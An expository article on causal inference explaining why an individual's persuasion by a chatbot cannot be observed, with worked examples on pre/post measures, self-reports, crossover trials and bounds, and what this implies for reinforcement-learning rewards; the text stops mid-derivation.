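# Why one person's persuasion cannot be observed, and what that means for training AI by reinforcement learning

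## Why can nobody observe how much one person was persuaded?

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, and count an argument as persuasive if it raises the answers. Suppose Ana spends 15 minutes discussing a housing policy with a chatbot instructed to win her over, and afterwards she reports 62. To know how much the chatbot persuaded her, we would also need to know what she would have reported that afternoon without the conversation. If that answer is 50, the chatbot moved her 12 points towards the policy. If it is 62, the chatbot had no effect, and if it is 70, the chatbot moved her 8 points away. Nobody can observe that answer, because Ana did have the conversation.

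Chatbots have become strong persuaders, so being unable to observe how much one person was persuaded has some practical importance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that chatbots out-persuaded professional canvassers and championship debaters. In one comparison, elite debaters raised agreement with a policy by 8.3 points, and chatbots raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Both figures are averages over groups, so they don't show how much any one listener was persuaded.

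Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a number for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high number. If the aim were persuasion, the obvious number to give the model after each conversation would be how much the conversation persuaded the listener, but nobody can observe that.

### Two answers, one of them missing

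Statisticians describe Ana's situation in terms of *potential outcomes*, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed in the 1970s. A potential outcome is the attitude a person would report under a given condition. Write Y(1) for the attitude with the persuasive conversation and Y(0) for the attitude without it. The *individual effect* for person *i* is the difference between that person's two potential outcomes:

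$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

We have to specify what "without it" means, because a person who skips one conversation does something else instead. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, people in the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, so Y(0) there means the attitude after such a chat. The same conversation would have a different effect if it were compared with reading a leaflet from the policy's opponents.

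The *average effect* is the mean of the individual effects over a group of *n* people, and a line of algebra turns it into something more useful:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i(1) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i(0)$$

Calculating the middle expression requires both numbers for every person, but the expression on the right requires only two means, which a researcher can estimate each from a different group of people.

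The table shows six invented people. The first three columns of numbers hold values that only an all-knowing observer could know. Rubin called a complete list of potential outcomes the Science Table. The last two columns hold what a researcher would know after randomly choosing three of the six people to have the conversation and giving the other three the control chat.

| Person | Y(1) | Y(0) | Individual effect | Y(1) on record | Y(0) on record |
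|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 62 | 50 | +12 | 62 | ? |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 0 | ? | 30 |
| Chloe | 74 | 70 | +4 | 74 | ? |
| Dev | 66 | 45 | +21 | ? | 45 |
| Ema | 54 | 60 | −6 | ? | 60 |
| Farid | 38 | 21 | +17 | 38 | ? |
| Mean | 54 | 46 | +8 | 58 | 45 |

The true average effect is 8 points, though nobody in the group has an individual effect of 8. The researcher subtracts 45 from 58 and gets 13, which is off by 5, a fairly lucky result with so few people. There are twenty ways to choose three of the six people for the conversation group, and the difference between the two groups ranges from −15.3 to 31.3 depending on who is chosen. The mean of those twenty differences is exactly 8, because each person is in the conversation group in ten draws and in the control group in the other ten, so every Y(1) and every Y(0) in the full table counts equally often. Random assignment therefore introduces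 no bias in either direction, only random error, which shrinks as the group grows. If the study enrolled a thousand copies of each of these six people, 95% of draws would give an estimate within about 0.8 points of the true average effect.

Drawing the groups from a hat matters because letting people choose their own group can bias the result. Suppose the three people who already like the policy best, Ana, Chloe and Ema, volunteer for the conversation, and the others take the control chat. The means are then 63.3 and 32, and the difference is 31.3, nearly four times the true average effect. With a thousand copies of each person, the difference would still be 31.3, because the error comes from who ends up in which group. Holland distinguished the mean of Y(1) over everybody from the mean of Y(1) over those who received the treatment, which are easy to confuse. The two agree if assignment is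 independent of the potential outcomes, as it is when a hat or a coin decides who goes in which group.

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a treatment slightly harms 500 simulated patients on average, by about half a point. Ding imagines a perfect doctor who knows how the treatment would affect each patient and treats only those it won't harm. The treated patients then do 2.17 points better than the untreated ones, so the treatment appears to help. A doctor who knows none of these effects and decides by coin flip finds a difference of −0.55 points, close to the true average effect.

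Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would pin it down to one value. Data from a randomised experiment identify the average effect but not Ana's individual effect. If her hidden 50 were 40 or 75 instead, all the data the researcher recorded would be the same. Enrolling more people makes the estimate of the average less noisy, but it doesn't supply Ana's missing outcome. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) points out that each new participant adds one observed outcome and one missing one.

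### When one person's treatment spills over

So far each person has had exactly two potential outcomes. This relies on an assumption statisticians call *no interference*, which is that a person's outcome under a given treatment is the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive" (Rubin's wording, reproduced in *Regression and Causality*, 2020).

Suppose Ana and Ben share an office. After her chat, Ana repeats two of the chatbot's arguments for the policy to Ben over lunch. Ben, who is in the control group, then reports 36 when he would otherwise have reported 30. He no longer has a single Y(0), because his answer depends on whether Ana had the conversation. The control group's mean rises from 45 to 47, so the researcher's estimate falls from 13 to 11, even though the chatbot was just as persuasive as before.

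Studies that recruit strangers online mostly avoid the problem of participants influencing each other, as colleagues in a shared office might. They can still have a milder form of it, because people often take part more than once. The attitude experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues drew 16,088 conversations from 4,055 listeners, about four each, so a listener's earlier conversations could have affected their response to a later one.

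Ding pairs the assumption of no interference with a second assumption, that each treatment has only one version. A chatbot generates new replies in each conversation, so Ana might have heard a statistic about rents or a story about a family. Y(1) therefore has a definite value, strictly speaking, only for one particular exchange. For a chatbot in general, Y(1) stands for an average over the exchanges it might have had with her.

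### Lamps and listeners

Holland gave the question marks in the table their usual name, the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. A unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a person, a household, a plot of land or a piece of equipment. Holland stressed the word "observe" because people are often quite sure of effects that they have not, strictly speaking, observed.

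He gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. The child cannot repeat that year with the standard programme, so nobody can ever know how much difference the new one made to that child's score. In the second, somebody flicks a light switch and the light comes on. Almost everyone would readily say that the switch turned on the light.

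Holland called the usual answer to the problem, averaging over a population, the statistical solution. It does not give the effect on a single unit. The scientific solution, as he called it, does, but it relies on assumptions that nobody can test. He described two forms of it.

One way to find the effect of a treatment uses a single unit. The outcome without the treatment must not depend on when it is measured (*temporal stability*), and going through one condition must not change how the unit responds to the next (*causal transience*). If both hold, one can measure the outcome under the control, then under the treatment, and subtract the first from the second. The other way uses two units that would respond identically (*unit homogeneity*). If one is treated and the other is not, the difference between their outcomes is the effect.

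A lamp can meet all of these conditions. With the switch off, it is dark now and would still be dark in ten seconds. Whether it was on or off earlier does not affect how it responds to the switch. A doubtful experimenter can flick the switch fifty times, or leave a second lamp from the same box untouched for comparison. Even here, confidence that the switch controls the light rests on background belief. Holland remarked that if the light had already been flickering on and off for no apparent reason, one flick of the switch would settle little.

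The first problem is that attitudes are not stable. Ana's opinion of a housing policy may change between two o'clock and half past because she saw a headline or had time to think, so we cannot assume that her answer before the conversation equals Y(0), the answer she would have given at half past two if the conversation had not happened.

The failure of transience is more serious, because an argument that works changes the person who hears it. Waiting a few weeks for the change to wear off doesn't reliably make Ana usable as her own control. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o was still present a month later. That figure is a group average, so it doesn't show when Ana would be back where she would have been without the conversation. Even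 after her attitude returns to its old value, she will still remember the arguments and may respond differently on hearing them again.

Repeating the treatment on one person increases the number of outcomes that go unobserved. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023), a paper on experiments with a single unit, treats the outcome at each moment as a function of all the treatments up to then, and notes that the standard assumption, that only the current treatment matters, rarely holds for such data. If a person either has or skips a persuasive conversation on each of ten days, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories, each with its own potential outcome on the tenth day. The person lives through only one of them, so to learn anything about the other 1,023, a researcher has to assume some simple rule for how past treatments affect later outcomes.

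The remaining option is to find a second person who would respond as Ana would. Laboratory scientists make unit homogeneity plausible by preparing specimens until they look the same in every relevant respect, but people cannot be prepared this way. A researcher might find someone of Ana's age, from her town, who would also have answered 50 without the conversation. But one person may say 50 out of indifference and another because she sees strong considerations on both sides, and a single fact about rents could move the first by twenty points and the second by none. Holland's caution that laboratory specimens that look identical might not respond identically applies even more strongly to people.

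### What reinforcement learning needs

Engineers who train AI systems face a related problem, because they too want to know what an action achieved. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

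The thermostat's rule for acting is its *policy*. In general, a policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A chatbot's policy is the language model itself. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the user's prompt as the situation and the model's reply as the action, so the policy gives each reply the model might write a probability.

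An *episode* is one complete run, which in much of the training of chat models is a single prompt and a single reply. For persuasion, the natural episode is longer. It is a complete conversation with one person that ends with a measurement of their attitude. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to maximize on average.

Most of the methods that concern us here are *policy gradient* methods. They make an action more probable in proportion to the reward that followed it. In its simplest form, the direction in which training adjusts the model is

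$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here *J* is the average reward, *R* is the reward of one episode, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ log π is the change to the model's internal settings that would make this action more likely, and 𝔼 is an average over many episodes. The *baseline*, *b*, is a number that training subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. Training makes an action more probable if it earns more than the baseline and less probable if it earns less. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken, subtracting it leaves the average direction of the adjustment unchanged.

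*Credit assignment* means working out how far an action, rather than luck or circumstance, produced an outcome. Marvin Minsky raised the problem in 1961, observing that success usually follows many decisions. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the core difficulty as distinguishing lucky outcomes from those caused by informed decisions, particularly when feedback comes late and gives little indication of what produced it. Persuasive conversations present the same difficulty. In the 2026 experiments, the listener typically exchanged six rounds of messages with the persuader before giving a final rating, so a single number reflects the combined effect of all six rounds.

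The last term is the *reward model*, a second model that learns from past outcomes to predict the reward of a new reply. Developers use one when they can't measure the reward directly, or when measuring it for every reply would cost too much. In ordinary chatbot training, people compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. For persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict belief change at each turn.

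### One sum, one listener

Much of the recent progress in reinforcement learning for language models has come from tasks with answers that a program can check. Ask a model for 17 × 24. If it writes 408 the reward is 1, and if it writes anything else the reward is 0. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the general formula, in which *y* is the model's answer and *y*\* the reference answer:

$$R(y, y^*) = \mathbf{1}[\,y \equiv y^*\,]$$

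The symbol **1** here equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not. *What Broke & Why* (2026) emphasises that the checking program returns the same score every time. One episode therefore fully establishes its own reward.

In the language of potential outcomes, Y(0) is the score if the model writes nothing. For the sum, we know Y(0) is 0, because the 408 would not appear on the page. The reward therefore equals the effect of the model's answer. Credit assignment is still a problem, because a correct answer can be a lucky guess and we still don't know which steps in the model's working deserve the credit.

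An arithmetic problem is also like a lamp in that trying it once doesn't change it, so a trainer can give the same problem to the same model four times. One common method, which Lambert describes, relies on this repetition. It takes the reward for each attempt and subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and one attempt in four is right. The other attempts average 0 for the right answer and one third for each wrong answer, so the right answer scores +1 and each wrong one scores −⅓.

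Suppose the chatbot now talks to Farid, and the trainer uses his final attitude as the reward. Farid reports 38. Ema, in another episode, reports 54, so her conversation earns the higher reward. But in the full table, the chatbot moved Farid 17 points towards the policy and Ema 6 points away from it. Chloe's conversation earns 74, the highest reward of the six, though she would have reported 70 without any persuasion. These final attitudes may all be measured accurately, but they don't measure how much the chatbot changed each person's attitude.

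The trainer also cannot run four conversations with Farid from the same starting point, as was possible with the sum, because Farid would begin the second conversation having already heard the first.

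## Can before-and-after answers or self-reports fill the gap?

Farid cannot report what he would have thought without the conversation. The simplest substitute is the answer he gives ten minutes before the conversation, which a researcher can subtract from the answer he gives afterwards.

### What goes into a 12-point gain

So far Y(1) and Y(0) have been the answers a person would give. To see what the subtraction contains, we have to separate an attitude from the slips and courtesies that creep in when someone reports it, so for the moment let Y(1) and Y(0) be free of both. Let *X* be the person's attitude just before the conversation, *e*₁ and *e*₂ the errors in the two answers, and *w* whatever the person adds to the second answer to please the researcher. Then

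$$\text{after} - \text{before} = \underbrace{Y(1)-Y(0)}_{\text{individual effect}} + \underbrace{Y(0)-X}_{\text{change anyway}} + \underbrace{e_2-e_1}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{w}_{\text{wish to please}}$$

Ben's individual effect in the full table is zero, because he would be at 30 with or without the conversation. Suppose he has it. Beforehand his attitude is 26, but he is careless with the slider and records 23. During the chat he remembers a letter from his landlord about the rent, as he would have without the chat, and this moves him to 30. Afterwards he overshoots by 2 points with the slider and adds 3 more because the chatbot was friendly and he guesses that somebody hopes it worked, so he records 35. His recorded gain is 12 points, with 4 from the letter, 5 from the two slider errors and 3 from courtesy. That equals Ana's true individual effect, even though the chatbot did not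 change Ben's attitude.

More data would remove only some of this error. If a thousand copies of Ben had the conversation, the slider errors would average out and the mean gain would settle at 7 points, 4 from the landlord's letter and 3 from politeness. Another thousand copies given the neutral control chat would also gain 4 points from the letter, so subtracting their gain would leave 3. Those 3 points are harder to remove because the control group has no persuader to please. Politeness would also distort the average effect in an ordinary randomised experiment. Survey researchers have found little evidence that people change their answers in this way, so *w* may usually be small.

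For Ben alone, we have one number and four unknown terms. Subtracting the control group's average change corrects for what happened to people in general, but not for the landlord's letter if Ben was the only one who got it.

### Regression to the mean

Even if no one's attitude changes, errors in people's answers can produce changes that look like persuasion. Consider everyone who first answers 20 on a scale where the average answer is 50. Some really are at 20. Others are at 30 and happened to answer 10 points too low, or at 10 and answered 10 points too high. Attitudes of 30 are more common than attitudes of 10 because they are closer to the average, so the group as a whole has answered too low. When the researcher asks again, the new errors are unrelated to the first ones, so the group's average rises.

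This is *regression to the mean*, which Francis Galton described in the nineteenth century after noticing that very tall parents tend to have children less tall than themselves. If the two answers have the same mean μ and the same spread, and a straight line describes how they are related, the expected second answer after a first answer of *b* is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{second} \mid \text{first}=b] = \mu + \rho\,(b-\mu)$$

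where ρ is the correlation between the two answers. With a mean of 50 and a correlation of 0.8, people who start at 20 will on average answer 26 the second time, and people who start at 80 will answer 74. A chatbot that did nothing would seem to win over its opponents and put off its supporters.

Picking out the people who changed most makes the problem worse. Suppose again that nobody's attitude moves, and that the error in each answer has a standard deviation of 5 points. The tenth of people with the largest gains would show an average gain of about 12 points, only because their first answers tended to be too low and their second too high. If the researcher asked them a third time, about half of that gain would vanish, because the upward error would not recur. The other half would remain, because the gain would still be measured from a first answer that was too low. Anyone who selects training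 conversations by how much the listener's answer rose will collect many of these false gains.

### When is the subtraction close enough?

The before-and-after difference is a fair approximation to the individual effect when little else could have changed the answer. It helps if the two questions are minutes apart, if the person has a settled view, and if several questions measure the attitude rather than one. It also helps if the members of a control group hardly change their answers. The spread of their changes indicates how far one person's difference could be from their individual effect. The average change isn't enough, because it would be zero if half of them rose by 10 points and half fell by 10. But even if nobody in the control group changed, that would not prove that Ben's answer would otherwise have stayed the same. Holland called this assumption temporal stability, and here it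 has to hold for Ben in particular.

Asking the question beforehand could itself change how people respond to the argument. Someone who has just said 40 might repeat it to look consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) tested this in six studies that compared the usual design, with one question at the end, to designs with repeated questions. The designs tended to give the same results, and the repeated questions made the estimates considerably more precise.

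A much larger replication found some distortion. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, put 13,163 Americans through six experiments each. They measured each person's attitude only once in two of the six, chosen at random, and twice in the others. In the sample most representative of the public, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for aid by 8.9 points out of 100 among those who answered once and by 6.5 points among those who answered twice. Over all 18 comparisons (six experiments in three samples), asking twice shrank the measured effect by 20%, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. It also cut the standard error roughly in half, which often outweighs a slight bias when estimating an average, and Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking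 twice for most experiments.

McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found the opposite distortion. An argument about corrupt officials lowered support for making Washington, D.C. a state by 2.2 percentage points when they compared separate groups, and by 9.2 points when they asked the same people before and after reading it. That difference could still be chance (p = 0.07), but it was larger in a second experiment. Nearly everybody favoured letting the government negotiate drug prices until they read that it could limit access to new drugs. Support then fell by 23 points in the comparison between groups and by 51 points in the before-and-after comparison. They suggest that people take a repeated question as an invitation to revise their answer, or assume that nobody would ask the same thing twice and so rate the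 argument instead of the policy.

These results may be compatible. In the foreign aid experiment, the control group also answered twice, so any effect that asking twice had on everyone cancelled out when the researchers compared the groups. McDonald and Hanmer had no group that answered twice without reading an argument in between. Their 51 points is a plain before-and-after difference, the kind of number we would have for Farid, and it is more than double the figure from the comparison between groups.

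### Asking people what changed their minds

Perhaps Farid could say how much the chatbot moved him, since he knows himself better than any researcher does. Pollsters often ask this sort of question. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Some commentators took this as a sign of the voters' depravity.

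Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, suggest more charitably that these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. The pollster had asked for the sign of the individual effect, but the voters replied with their current attitude. Psychologists call this *response substitution*. A diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service "terrible" if nobody asks about the food.

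If that is what happens, people should report less change once they have had a chance to state their attitude. For nine of the 11 pieces of information in their surveys, Graham and Coppock randomly chose some people to say how much they supported the politician or policy before saying whether the information had changed their support. The extra question cut the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points. The biggest drop was for a list of provisions in the 2017 tax cuts. Among Republicans who went straight to the question about change, 70% said the list made them more supportive, compared with 30% of those who first stated their support. Both groups read the same list and were chosen at random, so the list itself can hardly have moved one group so much more than the other. The groups were small, though, at 37 and 47 people.

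The most striking case concerns Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Because few people outside his district had heard of him, researchers could show one group a short profile that included the accusation and another group the same profile without it. Both groups rated how likely they would be to support him on a 7-point scale. A separate group read the profile with the accusation and answered the pollsters' usual question about change. The last column of the table comes from a different question, which asks people to imagine how they would have answered if they had read the other version.

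| | Said the accusation made them "less likely" to support him | Average effect in the experiment | Average effect from imagined answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% | 0.02 | −0.49 |
| Republicans | 24% | −2.01 | −1.07 |

According to people's self-reports, Cornish lost support among Democrats and kept most of it among Republicans. In the experiment, he lost 2 points among Republicans and no measurable support among Democrats.

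The Democratic figures don't quite prove that 87% of Democrats misjudged themselves. An average change near zero could result from many small falls and a few large rises. Democrats who had already put their chance of supporting a Republican at "nearly zero" couldn't give a lower answer. And because the experiment was small, the 95% interval for Democrats runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which includes a loss of half a point. The Republican figures are harder to reconcile with accurate self-reports. Most Republicans (57%) reported no change, while the average Republican's support fell by about a third of the scale's length.

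### Imagining the other answer

Graham and Coppock call the method behind the last column the *counterfactual format*. The person first gives their attitude and then imagines not having known about the accusation, and says how they would have answered in that case. (People who never saw the accusation do the reverse: they read it afterwards and answer again.) Write Ỹ(0) for the imagined answer. The estimate for someone who saw the information is

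$$\tilde{\tau}_i = Y_i(1) - \tilde{Y}_i(0)$$

The difference between a person's present attitude and their guess of Y(0) equals the individual effect if the guess is correct. The method lets people state their present attitude first, so they don't have to express it through an answer about change.

Asking for imagined answers worked much better than the usual question about change. Ten pieces of information and two parties gave 20 comparisons with an experiment. The usual question gave the wrong sign in 12 of them, and imagined answers gave the wrong sign in 3. The article described all 3 as cases where neither estimate could be distinguished from zero. Graham and Coppock later corrected this in their *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*. The description was true of two cases, but in the third, Cornish among Democrats, the imagined answers showed a clear fall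 and the experiment showed none. They also found two swapped column headings in an appendix, but the 87% and the estimates for Cornish did not change.

We can check imagined answers only as averages. People who never saw the accusation report a real Y(0), while people who saw it imagine one. Because chance decided who saw it, the two means should agree if people guess well. In 12 of 40 such tests, they differed by more than chance would explain. Even if the means agree, we can't tell whether any one person guessed correctly. Suppose Ana answers 62 after a conversation with a chatbot and Chloe answers 74. Ana guesses that she would have answered 58 without it, when the truth is 50, and Chloe guesses 62, when the truth is 70. Their mean guess equals the true mean of 60, but we would credit the chatbot with moving Ana 4 points and Chloe 12, when it moved Ana 12 and Chloe 4. Graham and Coppock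 describe their method as a measure of what people *believe* about effects.

Those beliefs may be wrong, because people tend to remember their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. Jordan and colleagues compared people's impressions of change with the answers they had given minutes earlier in the same survey. Among people whose answer had changed, 39% reported the correct direction, 50% said their view was about the same, and 11% reported the wrong direction. Some of the small changes were probably noise that nobody would notice. Still, these people only had to say whether their view had changed since earlier in the survey. To report an individual effect, they would also have had to work out how their view would have changed without the information.

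Researchers are most tempted to use imagined answers after a big news event, when it is too late for an experiment. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,011 Americans in June 2023, shortly after federal prosecutors indicted Donald Trump over classified documents. Half got the usual question about change, and half got the two-step version. Among Republican primary voters asked the usual question, 43% said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump and 16% said less likely. Those asked the two-step version put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average and guessed that it would have been 65.7% if they hadn't known about the indictment, which implies that knowing about it lowered their chance by 1.6 points.

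The two ways of asking therefore disagree about whether the indictment helped Trump, and no experiment can settle it, because more than nine in ten Americans had already heard the news. Barari and colleagues rule out the possibility that imagined answers miss small changes because the scale is too coarse. They used a scale from 0 to 100 and counted even a one-point difference as a change, yet only 13% of Republican primary voters showed a rise, while 69% gave the same number twice. Some of that 69% may have been right that the indictment made no difference, and others may have repeated their first answer to finish the survey quickly.

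### Deltas on ChangeMyView

The largest public collection of self-reported persuasion is probably ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains what changed. Researchers have treated the delta as a label for successful persuasion, comparing comments that earned one with similar comments that did not.

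A delta has some advantages over a pollster's question, because nobody prompts the poster for it and having to give a reason in public discourages careless awards. But it is still the poster's own judgement that a comment changed their mind, and it doesn't show what they would have thought without the comment. Suppose a poster who argues against building more housing gives a delta to a comment about rents. Without that comment, she might have changed her mind by evening after reading the twenty others, or she might never have changed it, and the delta would be the same in either case.

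Deltas also depend on politeness and on who posts. A polite poster may award one for a well-made point that barely changed her view, and another may change his mind overnight but never log in again to award one. Everyone who posts has chosen to invite disagreement, so a comment that earns deltas there might have no effect on Farid. A model trained to earn deltas would learn what makes people say they have changed their minds, which overlaps to an unknown degree with what actually changes them.

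### Giving one person both conditions

Doctors have the same problem with patients. A *crossover trial* seems to get around it by giving each patient both treatments, one after the other, in random order. A patient with chronic pain might take a drug for two weeks, take nothing for a week so that the drug can leave the body (a *washout*), and then take a placebo for two weeks. The researcher then has the same person's pain score under each condition.

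The scores come from different weeks, though, so the difference between a patient's scores is still not an individual effect. It may only show that one fortnight was better than the other. The statistician Stephen Senn has warned against sorting patients into responders and non-responders on such evidence. Suppose 70% of patients have less pain on the drug than on the placebo. The drug might always work for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it might work for every patient 70% of the time. To find out which, the researcher has to repeat the whole comparison with the same patients. If the drug works only for certain patients, the same 70% will do better on it both times, but if every patient has the same 70% chance each time, only 49% will.

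A *single-patient trial*, also called an N-of-1 trial, takes this repetition much further by switching one person between drug and placebo many times in random order. Suppose the patient's pain score varies from one period to the next with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single comparison of drug with placebo then has a standard error of about 14 points, which makes it nearly useless, but the average of twenty comparisons has a standard error of about 3. More data from one person therefore gives a better estimate of the drug's average effect on that person over the months of the trial. This works only if the condition is fairly stable and each dose wears off before the next period begins.

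A successful argument doesn't wear off so neatly. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what happens to a two-period experiment when the first treatment lingers. They write person *i*'s outcome in period *t* as

$$Y_{it} = \pi_{it} + d_t\,\tau_i + (t-1)\,\delta_i$$

Here π is the person's baseline in that period, *d* is 1 if they receive the treatment in that period and 0 if not, and τ is their individual effect. The last term, δ, is the *carryover*, which is any effect of the first period on the second. It can depend on which condition came first, and it drops out when *t* = 1 because there is no earlier period.

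Suppose a conversation moves everyone by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain a month later, about the proportion that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o in 2025. Suppose also that the control chat has no lasting effect and opinions don't otherwise change. People who have the control chat first show a difference of 10 points between their two sessions. People who have the persuasive conversation first are still 4 points up when they return for the control chat, so they show a difference of 6. The average is 8, which is 2 points too low, and a larger study would have the same bias. If the full 10 points were permanent, people who had the persuasive conversation first would show no difference.

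Researchers often test for carryover and combine the two periods if the test finds none. Liu and Zhang show that this is unsafe because, under ordinary conditions, the test has less power to detect carryover than the first period alone has to detect the treatment's effect. A study large enough for the test to be reliable would therefore hardly need the second period. In one example using real survey data, they subtracted 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from the second answers of everyone who had received the treatment first, and the test did not detect the change.

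They still recommend designs that give each person both conditions. In the published studies they reviewed, carryover differed between the two orders by about a third of the estimated effect on average. To overturn the typical finding, that difference would have had to be slightly larger than the effect itself. So these designs can often show whether a treatment raises or lowers the average. But this doesn't show that one person's number is reliable, because it also contains that person's own drift and error.

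Longer washouts would help. If a conversation's effect kept fading at the rate of that first month, about 6% of it would be left after three months. But twenty persuasive conversations with Ana about the same housing policy, three months apart, would take about five years. Her views on housing would have changed for other reasons by then, and she would have heard the chatbot's best arguments nineteen times before the last session.

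A researcher could instead use a different policy in each conversation. The researcher would randomly choose ten of twenty policies for the chatbot to argue for, and have Ana chat about something neutral before rating each of the others. As long as an argument about one policy doesn't affect her view of another, the difference between the average ratings in the two sets estimates the chatbot's average effect on Ana across those policies. Even if adjusting for her starting attitudes reduced the variation in her ratings to about 12 points from policy to policy, the standard error would be over 5 points. A few hundred policies would make the estimate precise enough to be useful, if Ana were willing to have that many conversations, but it would still be an average over policies. The chatbot's effect on her in the conversation about housing would remain unknown.

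## What does an average effect reveal about the people in it?

Suppose everyone in a large population has the same two potential outcomes as one of our six people, but nobody can tell which one. A big enough experiment would show that people report attitudes of 30, 38, 54, 62, 66 and 74 in equal shares after the conversation, and 21, 30, 45, 50, 60 and 70, also in equal shares, without it. The means differ by 8 points, which is the true average effect. But the recorded 62s and 50s come from different people, so the researcher can't tell that someone like Ana would report 62 with the conversation and 50 without it.

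Other pairings fit the records just as well. If we pair the two lists of answers in order from lowest to highest, every individual effect is between 4 and 12 points, so the chatbot moves everyone towards the policy. If we pair them in opposite orders, lowest with highest, the effects run from −40 to +53. The true effects run from −6 to +21. The mean effect is 8 in every case, because rearranging a column doesn't change its total.

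Statisticians call each list a *marginal distribution* and the way the two lists pair up, person by person, the *joint distribution*. A randomised experiment identifies both marginal distributions but not the joint distribution. Most questions about how many people a message affected, or in which direction, depend on the joint distribution.

### When support rises from 40% to 50%

The problem is easiest to see with a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose 40% of people support a policy without a message and 50% support it with the message. Each person is one of four types. The message *wins over* people who would support the policy only with it, and *drives away* people who would support it only without it. Everyone else would answer yes either way or no either way. The table shows three populations that would all produce these results.

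| Out of 100 people | Nobody driven away | An intermediate case | As many driven away as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won over | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Driven away | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Support it either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Support it neither way | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Write *w* for the share won over and *h* for the share driven away. People who support the policy either way count towards both the 50% and the 40%, so they cancel when we subtract:

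$$w - h = 0.50 - 0.40 = 0.10$$

Since *h* can't be negative, *w* is at least 10%. Everyone the message wins over is among the 50% who support the policy with it, so *w* is at most 50%, and *h* is therefore at most 40%. In general, if support is *p*₀ without the message and *p*₁ with it,

$$\max(p_1-p_0,\,0)\;\le\; w \;\le\; \min(p_1,\,1-p_0)$$

and subtracting the average effect from both ends gives the range for *h*. Statisticians call these limits *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*. They are *sharp*, which means that no value inside them can be ruled out without further information. A larger experiment would measure the 40% and the 50% more precisely, but the share driven away could still be anything from 0 to 40%.

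Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied this problem for companies that test changes to a website. If half of users click on the old version and half click on the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. Kallus proved that even unlimited data can't determine the share of users harmed, except in degenerate cases. In those cases, for every kind of user who would be switched to a different version, all users of that kind respond identically to at least one of the two versions.

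Knowing more about people can narrow the range, though. Kallus applies the bounds separately to each kind of person and then averages them. Suppose half of the people in our example lean towards the policy beforehand, and the message raises their support from 70% to 85%. The other half lean against it, and their support rises from 10% to 15%. Overall support still goes from 40% to 50%. But the message can have driven away at most 15% of those leaning towards the policy, because only 15% of them don't support it afterwards. It can have driven away at most 10% of those leaning against, because only 10% of them would have supported the policy without the message. Averaging the two groups lowers the most it can have driven away from 40% to 12.5%, and the most it can have won over from 50% to 22.5%.

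### How much do individual effects vary on an attitude scale?

On a scale from 0 to 100, we can also ask how widely individual effects spread around their average. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of Y(1) and Y(0), and let *r* be the correlation between the two potential outcomes across people. The standard deviation of the individual effects is

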